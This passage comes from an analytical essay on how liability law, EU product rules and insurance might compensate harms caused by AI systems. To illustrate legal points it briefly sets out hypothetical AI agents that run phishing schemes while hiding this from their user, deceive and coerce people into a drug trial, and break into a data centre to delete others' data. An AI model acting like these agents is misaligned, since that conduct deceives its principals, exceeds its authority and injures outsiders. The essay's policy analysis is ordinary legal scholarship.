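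In a comment under the essay, a reader objected that the hard question concerns injured people who have no contract with the developer. The terms a bystander would accept depend on what they could win in court without a contract, so contract law can't replace the tort rule that determines what they could win. A developer has no reason to offer anything to a bystander who can't sue.

Ball says that the contracts could include payments to third parties. But suppose a clause promising to compensate shops for outages would add $10 million to the expected cost of a deal between a developer and a hosting company. However they split that cost, together they would be $10 million better off without the clause, and the shops take no part in the negotiations. Ball accepts minimum standards for contracts, so a legislature could make the clause compulsory, but it would then have to decide which of the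 shops' losses count.

Ball also says that his system probably could not handle catastrophes on its own. He argues that managers tend to ignore such extreme costs instead of paying to prevent them, so liability gives them only a weak incentive. For these risks, he suggests technical standards or a collective insurance scheme with government support.

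## Liability rules in Rhode Island, Illinois and the European Union

Negligence law leaves many people harmed by an AI system without a claim. Legislatures can create new claims or remove existing ones. A Rhode Island bill proposed making developers pay for harm to people who were not using the system, while an Illinois bill would have freed developers from paying for the largest disasters. Neither bill has passed. The European Union's new product liability law compensates private individuals, whether or not they bought the product, but not businesses or public bodies.

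### Rhode Island's bill for people who never used the model

In early 2025, Rhode Island legislators introduced matching bills, H 5224 in the House and S 358 in the Senate. The House bill, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2025), would make developers strictly liable for "all injuries to a non-user" that meet two conditions.

- The model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult of sound mind had done it.
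- Neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended this or could reasonably have anticipated it.

The bill covers only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, along with copies and large modified versions of them. It excludes defamation.

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who supports strict liability for AI, helped design the Senate bill. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. The user did nothing wrong, so under current law the victims would have to show that the developer skipped a specific precaution that would have protected them, and there may be no such precaution. Under the bill, they would only have to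 show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person did it, and that neither the user nor any company in between was at fault.

Some torts, such as fraud, depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. The bill requires the court to presume that the model had whatever state of mind the court would infer if a person had acted the same way. A developer could rebut the presumption with evidence, but not by arguing that AI systems have no minds.

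The developer has two defences. One is that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. The other is a "capabilities failure", in which the model performed worse than its user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful in a person. If a program that can spot tumours too small for any radiologist to see misses one, its developer would owe nothing under the bill, because a radiologist who missed the same tumour would not have been careless.

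The developer is strictly liable, but only if its model does something that would be wrongful if a person did it. Employers are similarly liable for an employee's negligence at work, however careful they were in hiring.

Applying the human standard to AI agents also carries over its gaps. In the outage example, an agent's bad configuration closed thousands of shops. Under the economic loss rule, a human engineer who made the same mistake would usually owe the shops nothing, so a court might well find that the agent's conduct was not negligence towards them either. Courts do compensate fraud victims for stolen money, but the 2025 text also requires each injury to satisfy "the actual harm element of an ordinary negligence claim". A developer could argue that stolen money does not meet this requirement, though Weil's phishing example assumes that it does.

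### Why protect outsiders first?

Weil favors outsiders because they have no influence over the product. Users harmed by an AI system can switch to a competitor, demand compensation or stop using such systems, all of which cost the developer money. Weil concedes that this pressure is imperfect when harm is hard to detect or switching is expensive. A stranger whose identity an AI agent steals was never a customer, so the developer can't lose their business. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar case in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), describing liability as especially useful where the injured party could not have made an efficient contract with the developer.

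This argument is good support for covering outsiders but weaker support for leaving users out. Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that companies should pay for all physical injuries from AI products, whoever was at fault. Consumers misjudge risks, and their health and disability insurers don't charge them more for using a dangerous AI product. A patient using a medical app may therefore put little more pressure on its developer than a bystander would.

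The sponsors tried again in February 2026 with H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). Unlike the earlier bill, it would protect users as well as non-users, would not require actual harm, and would apply to developers of AI systems of any size.

But the 2026 version also strengthens the two defences so that they bar claims under other laws too. Suppose a developer knows that a $1 million fix would halve its diagnostic model's errors, but doesn't make it because the model is already as accurate as a competent doctor. Under the 2025 version, the developer would have a defence to strict liability, but an injured patient could still sue for ordinary negligence. The 2026 version would bar both claims. It protects more people from models that perform worse than humans, but gives everyone less protection from models that match human performance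 and could be much better. Models of the second kind may become more common than the first as AI systems improve.

Businesses opposed both versions. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025), which claims to represent 6,280 businesses, objected to the first. TechNet (2026), a trade association of technology companies, told the House Judiciary Committee that the second version would make the state a "national outlier". It argued that liability regardless of care would remove the incentive to invest in safety. The standard economic model predicts the opposite for a company that can pay its damages, because every accident it prevents saves it money. TechNet's argument is more convincing for small developers that couldn't pay, and the 2026 version would have covered many of them. Someone who adapts a free model and publishes the result could owe damages for a stranger's use of it, which they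 can't control.

TechNet also argued that strict liability is for inherently dangerous activities, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares building frontier models to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The existing doctrine applies to uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Using AI is no longer uncommon, but only a few companies train frontier models, so Weil's comparison fits those companies much better than it fits every developer under H 8052. The experts disagree about whether these companies' work remains highly dangerous despite reasonable care.

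None of the three bills had left committee, according to the available records. A House committee held H 5224 for further study on 11 February 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025), and BillTrack50 (2025) lists the same outcome for S 358 on 18 March. Rhode Island committees often hold a bill for further study to shelve it without voting it down. BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026) lists H 8052 as in committee since 27 February 2026, and on 1 April TechNet was still urging the committee to hold it.

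### Making near misses expensive

Even a strict liability law that covered everyone would have little effect on harm too large for the developer to pay for. Weil proposes collecting for that harm in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been worse.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough patients honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some become seriously ill. A court can award those patients damages. But the system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and a more capable one might have waited for a chance to do far more harm. Weil wants the developer to pay for the risk of that larger disaster as well.

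Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive award:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the harm, as expected when the developer trained or released the model, that no court could make the developer pay for. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is the total harm from the model that courts can compensate. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is connected to the larger risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the chance of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that chance by only 10 percent. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries.

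Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so N is $100 million. The model also causes $20 million of ordinary harm, including $2 million to one injured patient. If the patient's injury has an average connection to the larger risk, the patient receives a tenth of N, or $10 million, in punitive damages on top of the $2 million. If the injury has only a fifth of the average connection, the punitive award is $2 million.

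Across all the cases, the developer now pays $120 million instead of $20 million, which changes the precautions it buys. The table lists three precautions that cost $30 million each.

| What the precaution halves | Saving from ordinary damages | Saving with punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm only | $10M | $10M |
| Chance of catastrophe only | $0 | $50M |
| Both | $10M | $60M |

The developer buys none of the three if it faces only ordinary damages, but if it also faces punitive damages, it buys the last two, which are the two worth buying from society's point of view. The figures are based on the assumptions that the developer can pay, that every victim sues successfully and that at least some ordinary harm still occurs.

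That last assumption matters because a developer that prevented every small accident would also prevent the lawsuits in which anyone could claim punitive damages. In a discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that companies might remove the warning signs of a catastrophe without doing much to prevent it. He therefore wants courts to give heavy weight to the connection between each injury and the larger risk. This would discourage a developer from concentrating on accidents unrelated to that risk, but it wouldn't help if nobody were hurt, because there would be no lawsuit.

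Near misses also have to be common. If a developer can pay at most $10 billion for each near miss and 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, courts could collect enough in advance to cover a $10 trillion catastrophe. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, they could collect $100 billion. Weil says that if near misses are rare, governments may need to require approval before release.

American law would have to change first. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. A statute would still have to respect the Constitution, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of ordinary damages would be acceptable. The patient's $10 million award is five times the ordinary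 damages, but it would be fifty times if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000.

The most serious objection is that a court would have to estimate N. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, N is $10 million if the chance is one in a million and $10 billion if it is one in a thousand. The patient's share would then be $1 million or $1 billion, and respected experts could testify for either. Weil suggests estimating, for each way the model might cause a catastrophe, the chance that it could do so and the chance that it would. The sum would be a minimum, since nobody can list every way. The jury would also have to judge the risk by what the developer knew or should have known beforehand, and ignore the fact that the accident happened.

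In a commentary for LawAI, Weil replies that a regulator deciding whether to allow a model has to estimate the same risk. But regulators don't usually need a precise figure. A model may be plainly too dangerous whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, whereas the punitive award would be ten times larger at the higher risk.

Weil also argues that liability works when people disagree about risk, because they don't have to agree on anything until someone is hurt. In a model by Guerreiro and colleagues, liability fails when people disagree, because an optimistic developer expects to pay few damages and so releases too much. Weil would add compulsory insurance, so that the insurer, a more cautious company, also has to judge the risk. In an economic model by Chen, damages above the actual harm can increase welfare by discouraging companies from giving AI too much autonomy,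 which supports part of Weil's proposal. But Chen also finds that when research can target extreme risks specifically, liability cannot achieve the best outcome, and regulating those risks may do better.

Even a generous version of the scheme would not cover some losses. Weil notes that nobody would be entitled to sue over AI interference in an election, because the harm falls on the public in general.

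### Illinois and the hundred-casualty shield

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. The bill defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in property. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable for such harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

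To qualify for immunity, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on the model, and follow the protocol "prior to the release". Read literally, that wording would let a developer keep its immunity even if it neglected the protocol afterwards. A developer that follows a similar law in another state would also count as complying, so publishing the documents that California already requires might have been enough to gain immunity in Illinois, without any new precautions.

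The shield would protect a developer that was merely careless. Suppose such a developer releases a model that helps a terrorist kill 99 people, and courts value each death at $10 million. If the victims' families can prove negligence, the developer owes $990 million, but it would owe nothing if the terrorist had killed 100 people.

Under California's threshold, a developer has a reason to argue that a loss is too small to count, because risks below the threshold need no plan. In Illinois, the developer would want the loss to count as large. In the earlier example of a $1.2 billion cyberattack on hospitals, $500 million of the loss was cancelled operations and overtime. To be able to sue, the hospitals would argue that only the other $700 million is damage to property rights, while the developer would argue that the full $1.2 billion is.

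If the developer won, the hospitals would bear whatever their insurance did not cover. Their insurers would have no claim against the developer either, and would probably raise premiums, which would spread the loss to other hospitals. Public programs would pay to treat injured patients and could not recover the cost from the developer. The bill shields only developers, so victims could still sue a company that had carelessly deployed the agent. That company might be much smaller than the developer and know much less about the model.

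OpenAI supported the bill in the spring of 2026, while Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Fortune, 2026). Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, an advocacy group, said that 90 percent of Illinois residents in the group's poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026). That figure may exaggerate the opposition, because a group campaigning against the bill chose the question, and "exempt from liability" leaves out the conditions on the bill's liability shield.

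In May, OpenAI withdrew its support for the shield. Caitlin Niedermeyer, its representative, told the Illinois Senate that the company had backed SB 3444 because it would help coordinate safety rules and bring state law closer to emerging national standards. She said that OpenAI had been silent on the shield and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement, Capitol Fax reported. Her explanation is odd because the shield was the bill's main provision, and the publication requirements existed only as conditions for it.

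A better defence of SB 3444's liability shield is that huge damages add little deterrence once a developer cannot pay them. But the prospect of bankruptcy can still make a developer careful, particularly under a negligence rule, and the bill would have removed that incentive too. It would also have protected companies that could pay a $1 billion judgment in full.

Illinois's SB 3444 stalled in a subcommittee on AI and social media, with its committee deadline extended to 24 April (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). Legislators passed another bill, SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported. The vote was 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

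Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report incidents and hire outside auditors every year. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) gives the law's threshold for property damage as $1 million. That is probably an error for $1 billion, the threshold in California's law, since the report describes SB 315 as modelled on that law and New York's. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. An amendment specifies that the law gives private citizens no new right to sue. Victims do keep the claims that SB 3444 would have taken away.

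### Europe compensates natural persons

The European Union adopted its revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, in October 2024. The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if nobody proves they were careless, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, so an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside commercial activity.

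Only natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies or public bodies, have a right to compensation. They do not have to be users. A pedestrian struck by a delivery robot has the same claim as the robot's owner. Three kinds of damage count:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property
- destruction or corruption of data

The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself, since the buyer can rely on the contract. It also excludes property used only for work. The rule for data is stricter and excludes any data used for work, even if it also has personal uses, because legislators feared too many lawsuits. If a defective AI program ruins a freelance photographer's laptop and erases everything on it, the laptop's full value counts as long as the photographer also used it for personal purposes. The lost family photographs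 count too, but wedding pictures taken for clients do not.

The directive does not cover purely financial loss. If the laptop's battery explodes and breaks the photographer's arm, the photographer can claim lost earnings as well as medical costs, because the injury caused them. A shopkeeper who loses a day's sales in an outage has no claim, because the shopkeeper has suffered no injury or property damage. The directive does not cover discrimination or breaches of privacy either, although other laws may provide a remedy.

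Within these limits, the directive is generous to claimants. The 1985 version excluded the first €500 of property damage and let countries cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical products at €70 million or more. The new version removes both the exclusion and the cap, and a developer can't avoid liability through its contracts. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They may also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

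A developer can usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence could matter for a frontier model that behaves in a way no researcher anticipated, though countries may disallow it under certain conditions.

Article 5 also allows a claim by anyone who has taken over the injured person's right to compensation by law or by contract, such as an insurer. If a home insurer pays a family €2,000 to recover deleted photographs, it can seek that money from the developer. A factory's insurer cannot do the same, because the factory had no claim under the directive to pass on.

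A directive takes effect through national laws, and the deadline for passing them is also 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's 1989 product liability act. If a country misses the deadline, victims generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim who is still left with a loss may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay. Taxpayers would then bear a loss that the directive assigns to the manufacturer.

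The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have given people, companies and public bodies suing under national negligence rules access to evidence about high-risk systems, and let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused an AI system's behaviour. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

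The withdrawal did not change which losses can be compensated, because the proposal would have left that to each country's law. It mainly hurts claimants that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as factories and towns. They can still sue for negligence, but they have to prove their case under rules that vary by country. French law, for example, is more willing than German law to compensate purely financial loss.

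### One rogue agent under three laws

Suppose a travel company asks an AI agent to find cheap storage for its files. The agent breaks into someone else's data centre and makes room by deleting a family's photographs, a factory's production data and a town's planning records. Nobody at the travel company could have foreseen this. The family pays $2,000 to a recovery service, the factory loses $8 million and the town spends $1 million.

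| Who lost data | Rhode Island's 2025 bill | Illinois SB 3444, had the damage reached $1B | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Strict liability | No claim unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally | Strict liability for a defect, if the data was purely private |
| Factory | Strict liability | The same | No claim |
| Town | Strict liability | The same | No claim |

All three victims could bring claims under the Rhode Island bill, because none of them was using the agent and a person who did what the agent did would have committed a crime. The factory's claim could include output lost because its data was destroyed, if the court treated the data as property. If the factory itself had been using the agent, it would have had no claim under the 2025 bill but might have had one under the 2026 version.

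In Illinois, $9 million of damage is far below the $1 billion threshold at which SB 3444 would have shielded the developer. The victims could sue for negligence under existing law, but they would have to prove that the developer was careless. If the agent had destroyed enough data to do $1 billion of damage, SB 3444 would have blocked those claims, and the family would have lost its $2,000 claim because of the size of other victims' losses.

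The EU directive covers only the family. If the family kept a backup, it has no claim for the lost data, because getting the data back costs nothing. National law determines whether the family can recover anything for distress. The factory and the town would have to rely on national negligence law or on their own contracts with the data centre.

Suppose similar agents could destroy the data of many families, factories and towns at once, costing them $10 million, $200 million and $40 million respectively. A $5 million precaution would cut the chance of this from 10 percent to 5 percent, reducing society's expected losses by $12.5 million. Under the Rhode Island bill, the developer would save that full amount in expected damages and would buy the precaution. Under the EU directive alone, it would save $0.5 million and would not buy the precaution unless it also expected factories and towns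 to win negligence cases.

If every loss were five times as large, the precaution would be worth $62.5 million to society, but under SB 3444 it would save the developer nothing in damages as long as skipping it was careless and not reckless.

### What Congress might change

The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is the most direct federal proposal on liability. It would let people bring product liability claims under federal law against AI developers and the companies that deploy their systems. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake & Andersson, explains that the act would override state law only where the two conflict. States could therefore probably keep rules that protect more people, but wherever the federal act allowed a claim, it would probably override a shield like the one in SB 3444. The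 bill will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it.

The FRONTIER Act creates no claim for victims, and it leaves in place generally applicable state laws such as negligence. A strict liability law written only for AI developers, like Rhode Island's, is not generally applicable, but it might well survive because the act would override the states only on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

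If SB 3444 had passed, the FRONTIER Act could also have ended its effect. The Illinois bill would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, and victims of the largest disasters would then have regained their right to sue for negligence.

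## When insurers carry the loss, or refuse to

When a court orders a developer to pay damages, the developer's insurer may pay part of them. The insurer then loses money if the developer is careless, so it may try to make the developer more careful. But insurers also choose which losses to cover, and since 2025 many American insurers have received permission to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies.

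### Own losses and other people's

First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as a burned data center or income lost while a service is down. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others.

Suppose the developer in the outage example buys first-party and liability cover from different insurers. The outage would cost the developer $0.5 billion and everyone else $24.5 billion. Measure A, the $50 million test environment, cuts the probability of the outage from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the developer buys measure A, the first-party insurer saves at most $5 million in expected claims. That insurer has no reason to ask about other people's losses, because it will never pay for them. A liability insurer whose policy pays up to $4 billion saves up to $40 million in expected claims.

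Even the liability insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the losses that a court would make the developer pay, up to the policy's limit. If the economic loss rule reduced the compensable losses to $1 billion, measure A would save the insurer just $10 million. Insurance therefore can't make up for a liability rule that leaves out most victims.

First-party cover can protect outsiders when the same insurer covers them too. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next to it, but its owner has no financial reason to consider them. An insurer that covers most of the neighborhood does, because it would pay for damage to those houses too. An insurer covering thousands of businesses that use the same AI model would likewise gain if the model became safer, but it would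 usually have no contract with the developer that would let it demand changes.

### What an insurer can demand

An insurer can reward precautions with a lower premium. Suppose the developer can pay $4 billion in damages and the law requires it to carry another $4 billion of liability cover. If the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay, the premium is $80 million without measure A and $40 million with it. Under strict liability, the uninsured developer rejected measure A because it cost $50 million and saved only $45 million. The lower premium raises that saving to $85 million, so the developer now buys measure A.

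The developer would not have bought this policy voluntarily. An outage that cost other people $24.5 billion would bankrupt the developer with or without $4 billion of cover, so the policy would benefit only the victims.

An insurer can make measure A a condition of cover instead of adjusting the price. It must then check that the developer complies. Cyber insurers once relied on long annual questionnaires but now scan their customers' systems continuously. They have also largely agreed to require some basic protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often test a model in simulations before they agree to cover its errors, which amounts to an outside audit.

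Insurers can also pay for research into preventing losses. American car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags. A frontier developer that funds safety research bears the whole cost, while its competitors share the benefit. An insurer of several developers would gain more of that benefit because it would pay fewer claims.

Finally, an insurer can refuse to issue a policy or to pay a claim. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that such refusals could strengthen the industry's voluntary safety agreement. If staff reported a danger internally and executives ignored it, an insurer might in some cases refuse to cover the executives' personal liability. That could make executives act on such reports, but it could also make them prefer that staff not report dangers at all.

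Trout points to large improvements in safety after insurers became involved. Deaths per mile on American roads fell by 90 percent over the twentieth century, and workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after the law made employers liable for injuries. But roads, machines and safety laws also improved, so the figures don't show how much of the gain was due to insurers. American fuel tanks allow a cleaner comparison, because their owners could rely on public funds in some states and had to buy private insurance in others.

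### How cover can weaken care

Once a developer has paid a fixed premium, preventing an accident saves money mainly for its insurer. Insurers limit this moral hazard by making the policyholder pay the first part of each loss, called the deductible, but a larger deductible leaves more of the loss uninsured.

The problem is worst when the premium doesn't depend on safety. Hindustan Times reports that, according to the broker Aon, more than 90 percent of the AI risk insurers carry is "silent", meaning it falls under conventional policies that neither include nor exclude AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs Trout, found much the same in a report it wrote with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Insurers have barely priced this risk, so a business that lets an AI agent make payments unsupervised may pay the same premium as one that checks each payment. PYMNTS's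 *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) notes that some people in the industry dismiss these warnings as a campaign to sell AI policies.

Trout argues that even a crude premium can help. A premium that rises with the number of people using a model gives the developer a reason to limit a risky release, which negligence law rarely does. But if the premium depends only on the number of users, it gives the developer no reason to buy measure A.

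An insurer can also reduce the damages it pays without reducing the harm. After some cyberattacks, insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, so that the findings could not be used as evidence of negligence. The company then learned less about how to prevent another attack. Trout thinks solving this requires changing the law to compel disclosure and make clearer who is liable.

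Insurance can help a dangerous product spread when the insurer doesn't understand the risk. Before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed complex securities that they could not properly assess, including some built from risky mortgages. According to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, the guarantees made these securities more attractive to investors. Insurance for AI companies could have a similar effect. Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell specialty policies to the major AI companies as a way to reassure regulators and investors, even when the policy covers far less than the possible loss.

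### Exclusions and small policies

The Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard policy forms that most American business insurers use, published a set of exclusions for generative AI in July 2025. Insurers can choose whether to add them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for that last category. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes another, CG 35 08, which removes cover for injuries and damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

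By 31 July 2026, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force, according to Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that regulators approved more than 80 percent of requests for such exclusions from insurers including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers.

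These figures count filings, not policies. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't oblige it to. AIG, one of the largest insurers, told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusions. Bloomberg Law described the rollout as limited so far and advised companies to worry more about older exclusions that can also apply to AI, such as those for data losses.

When an exclusion applies, the policyholder bears the loss, and the victims bear whatever the policyholder can't pay. Suppose a contractor uses an AI program to calculate the load on a balcony. The balcony collapses, and the injured people are owed $3 million, but the contractor has only $500,000. An ordinary policy with a high enough limit would pay them in full. With the CG 40 47 exclusion, the contractor loses everything it has, and the injured people or their health insurers bear the other $2.5 million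 unless they can recover it from the AI company.

The exclusion may make the contractor more careful, since its own money is now at stake. But the contractor still has reason to count only a sixth of the harm. Contractors can't easily buy the missing cover elsewhere, because Trades Coverage found no state-approved standalone product for them. The exclusions change little for the shops in the outage example, because general liability policies mainly cover physical harm and the shops mostly lost sales.

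For frontier developers, the policies on sale are tiny compared with their possible liabilities. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. It would take 600 such policies to cover a $30 billion loss. In October 2025, Semafor relayed conflicting reports of how much cover OpenAI had for new AI risks, the highest being $300 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

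Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. He is more worried that a fault in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Insurance normally works because most policyholders have no accident in a given year, so their premiums pay for the few that do. Those premiums wouldn't be enough if one model failed everywhere it was used.

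Past claims are also a poor guide to such a disaster. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that misinformation dominates the recorded AI incidents and intellectual property dominates the lawsuits. Insurers can use these records to estimate what a copyright case costs, but not how often an AI agent might shut down a power grid.

In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Allen (2026) argues that insurers are in effect regulating AI by withdrawing from it. Insurers know much less about the systems than the companies that build them. To create a market in which insurance speeds up the use of AI, Allen proposes four measures, including an incident database at NIST, the federal standards agency.

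His concern has a precedent. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and they quickly limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Banks often lend only to insured projects, so major construction stalled until the government stepped in with subsidized cover. Slower adoption does harm when AI is safer or more useful than what it would replace. But when a company holds back because it would have to pay for its own accidents, liability law is working as designed. Underpriced insurance would encourage the company to go ahead but wouldn't make the product safer.

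### Trout's test for insurance as regulation

In his 2025 article, Trout asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that their cover creates. His answer depends on how careful a company would be without insurance. If its customers and the courts already make it careful, insurance has little to improve and may only make it less careful. If something makes it careless, an insurer might correct the problem. He therefore expects insurers to help least with small accidents and with accidents that hurt a company's own customers, and most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders.

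Trout gives many reasons why frontier developers might be careless. They could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and they are racing for a market in which the winner may take most of the profit. An accident like the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry, but each company would rather have others pay to prevent it. The developer most willing to race ahead is also likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

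Whether insurers would make AI developers more careful depends on the kind of risk, policyholder and insurer, and on how insurers compete. Trout wants the law to make a few major developers insure against catastrophes, and rejects a broad requirement to carry some insurance. Under his proposal, a single specialized insurer would cover them all, so it would gain from safety research that helped any of them and wouldn't have to relax its demands to keep customers. The law would also ban pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a captive's losses are still its parent's and it can't realistically refuse to cover its parent.

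Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, a nonprofit that its policyholders own. If developers wouldn't form one, Trout suggests that the government could require insurers to create a joint company instead. He also thinks liability for catastrophes should not require proof of fault, because insurers would then have less to gain from skilled lawyers and more from safer models.

Trout answers the complaint that insurers lack data with an example from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers had very little experience of reactor accidents, but their estimate of one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation proved roughly right. The latest government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years. The example is impressive, but developers replace AI models within months, while a reactor stays much the same for decades. Trout concedes that this speed of change is a serious difficulty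 but notes that insurers can test a live AI system far more cheaply than a reactor.

His mutual also has a weakness that an ordinary insurer does not. Trout argues that no single developer would control its board, but the developers would control it together, and all of them would want low premiums and quick approval of new models. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, academics who study insurance, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that improves safety. Trout agrees that they won't without government intervention.

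### Making rivals pay the shortfall

Other proposals would draw money from outside the insurance industry. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $30 billion in compensable losses to other people, and its developer can pay $10 billion. A precaution would cost $200 million a year and cut the chance to 1 percent. It would prevent $300 million of expected harm a year, but under strict liability it would save the developer only $100 million, so the developer would turn it down. If the disaster happened, the victims would bear the remaining $20 billion.

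Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would make the other frontier developers pay that $20 billion. He borrows the idea from American state guaranty funds, through which insurance companies pay a failed competitor's claims. If the developer had four rivals and they shared the bill equally, each would pay $5 billion.

The developer that caused the disaster would still pay $10 billion, so its incentive wouldn't change. The scheme prevents harm only if the rivals put pressure on that developer. They would save $200 million a year between them if the developer took the precaution, and a contribution of just over $100 million would persuade it. But each rival would save only $50 million, so none would pay the contribution alone and each would prefer to let the others pay. Friedman expects the companies to overcome this through agreements on safety practices, outside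 audits and shared safety tools. They might also insure one another through a mutual, as many large American law firms do.

Friedman would divide the bill according to how risky each company is, using measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These measures mostly reflect a company's size. A company could reduce its share by staying small, but testing its models more carefully would reduce it only if the formula also measured safety.

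Friedman also considers making the rivals pay before the responsible developer has run out of money. This might be wise if the developer's bankruptcy would interrupt important safety work or let a less careful company buy its technology. But if the developer had to pay only the first $4 billion, the precaution would save it $40 million instead of $100 million, so it would have less reason to take it. To offset this moral hazard, he suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the developer must repay. He argues that moral hazard would in any case do less damage under his scheme than under current law, because competitors who could monitor the developer would bear the cost of its carelessness instead of the public.

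The main objection is collusion. Companies that monitor one another's safety would learn about their competitors' models and release dates. An agreement to delay a dangerous model could also keep a cheap competitor off the market. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under antitrust law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. That exemption would make abuses harder to challenge. The rivals would also want the responsible developer to win in court, since they would owe $20 billion if it lost. They might help it contest the victims' claims, or keep quiet about evidence they found while monitoring it.

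Shared liability could also spread one company's failure to others. A disaster might frighten customers away from every AI company just as the bills arrived. If one of the four rivals couldn't pay, the other three would owe about $6.7 billion each. Today's largest developers could probably afford that, but the whole industry could not pay for a catastrophe like Friedman's example, the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

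### Selling the risk to investors

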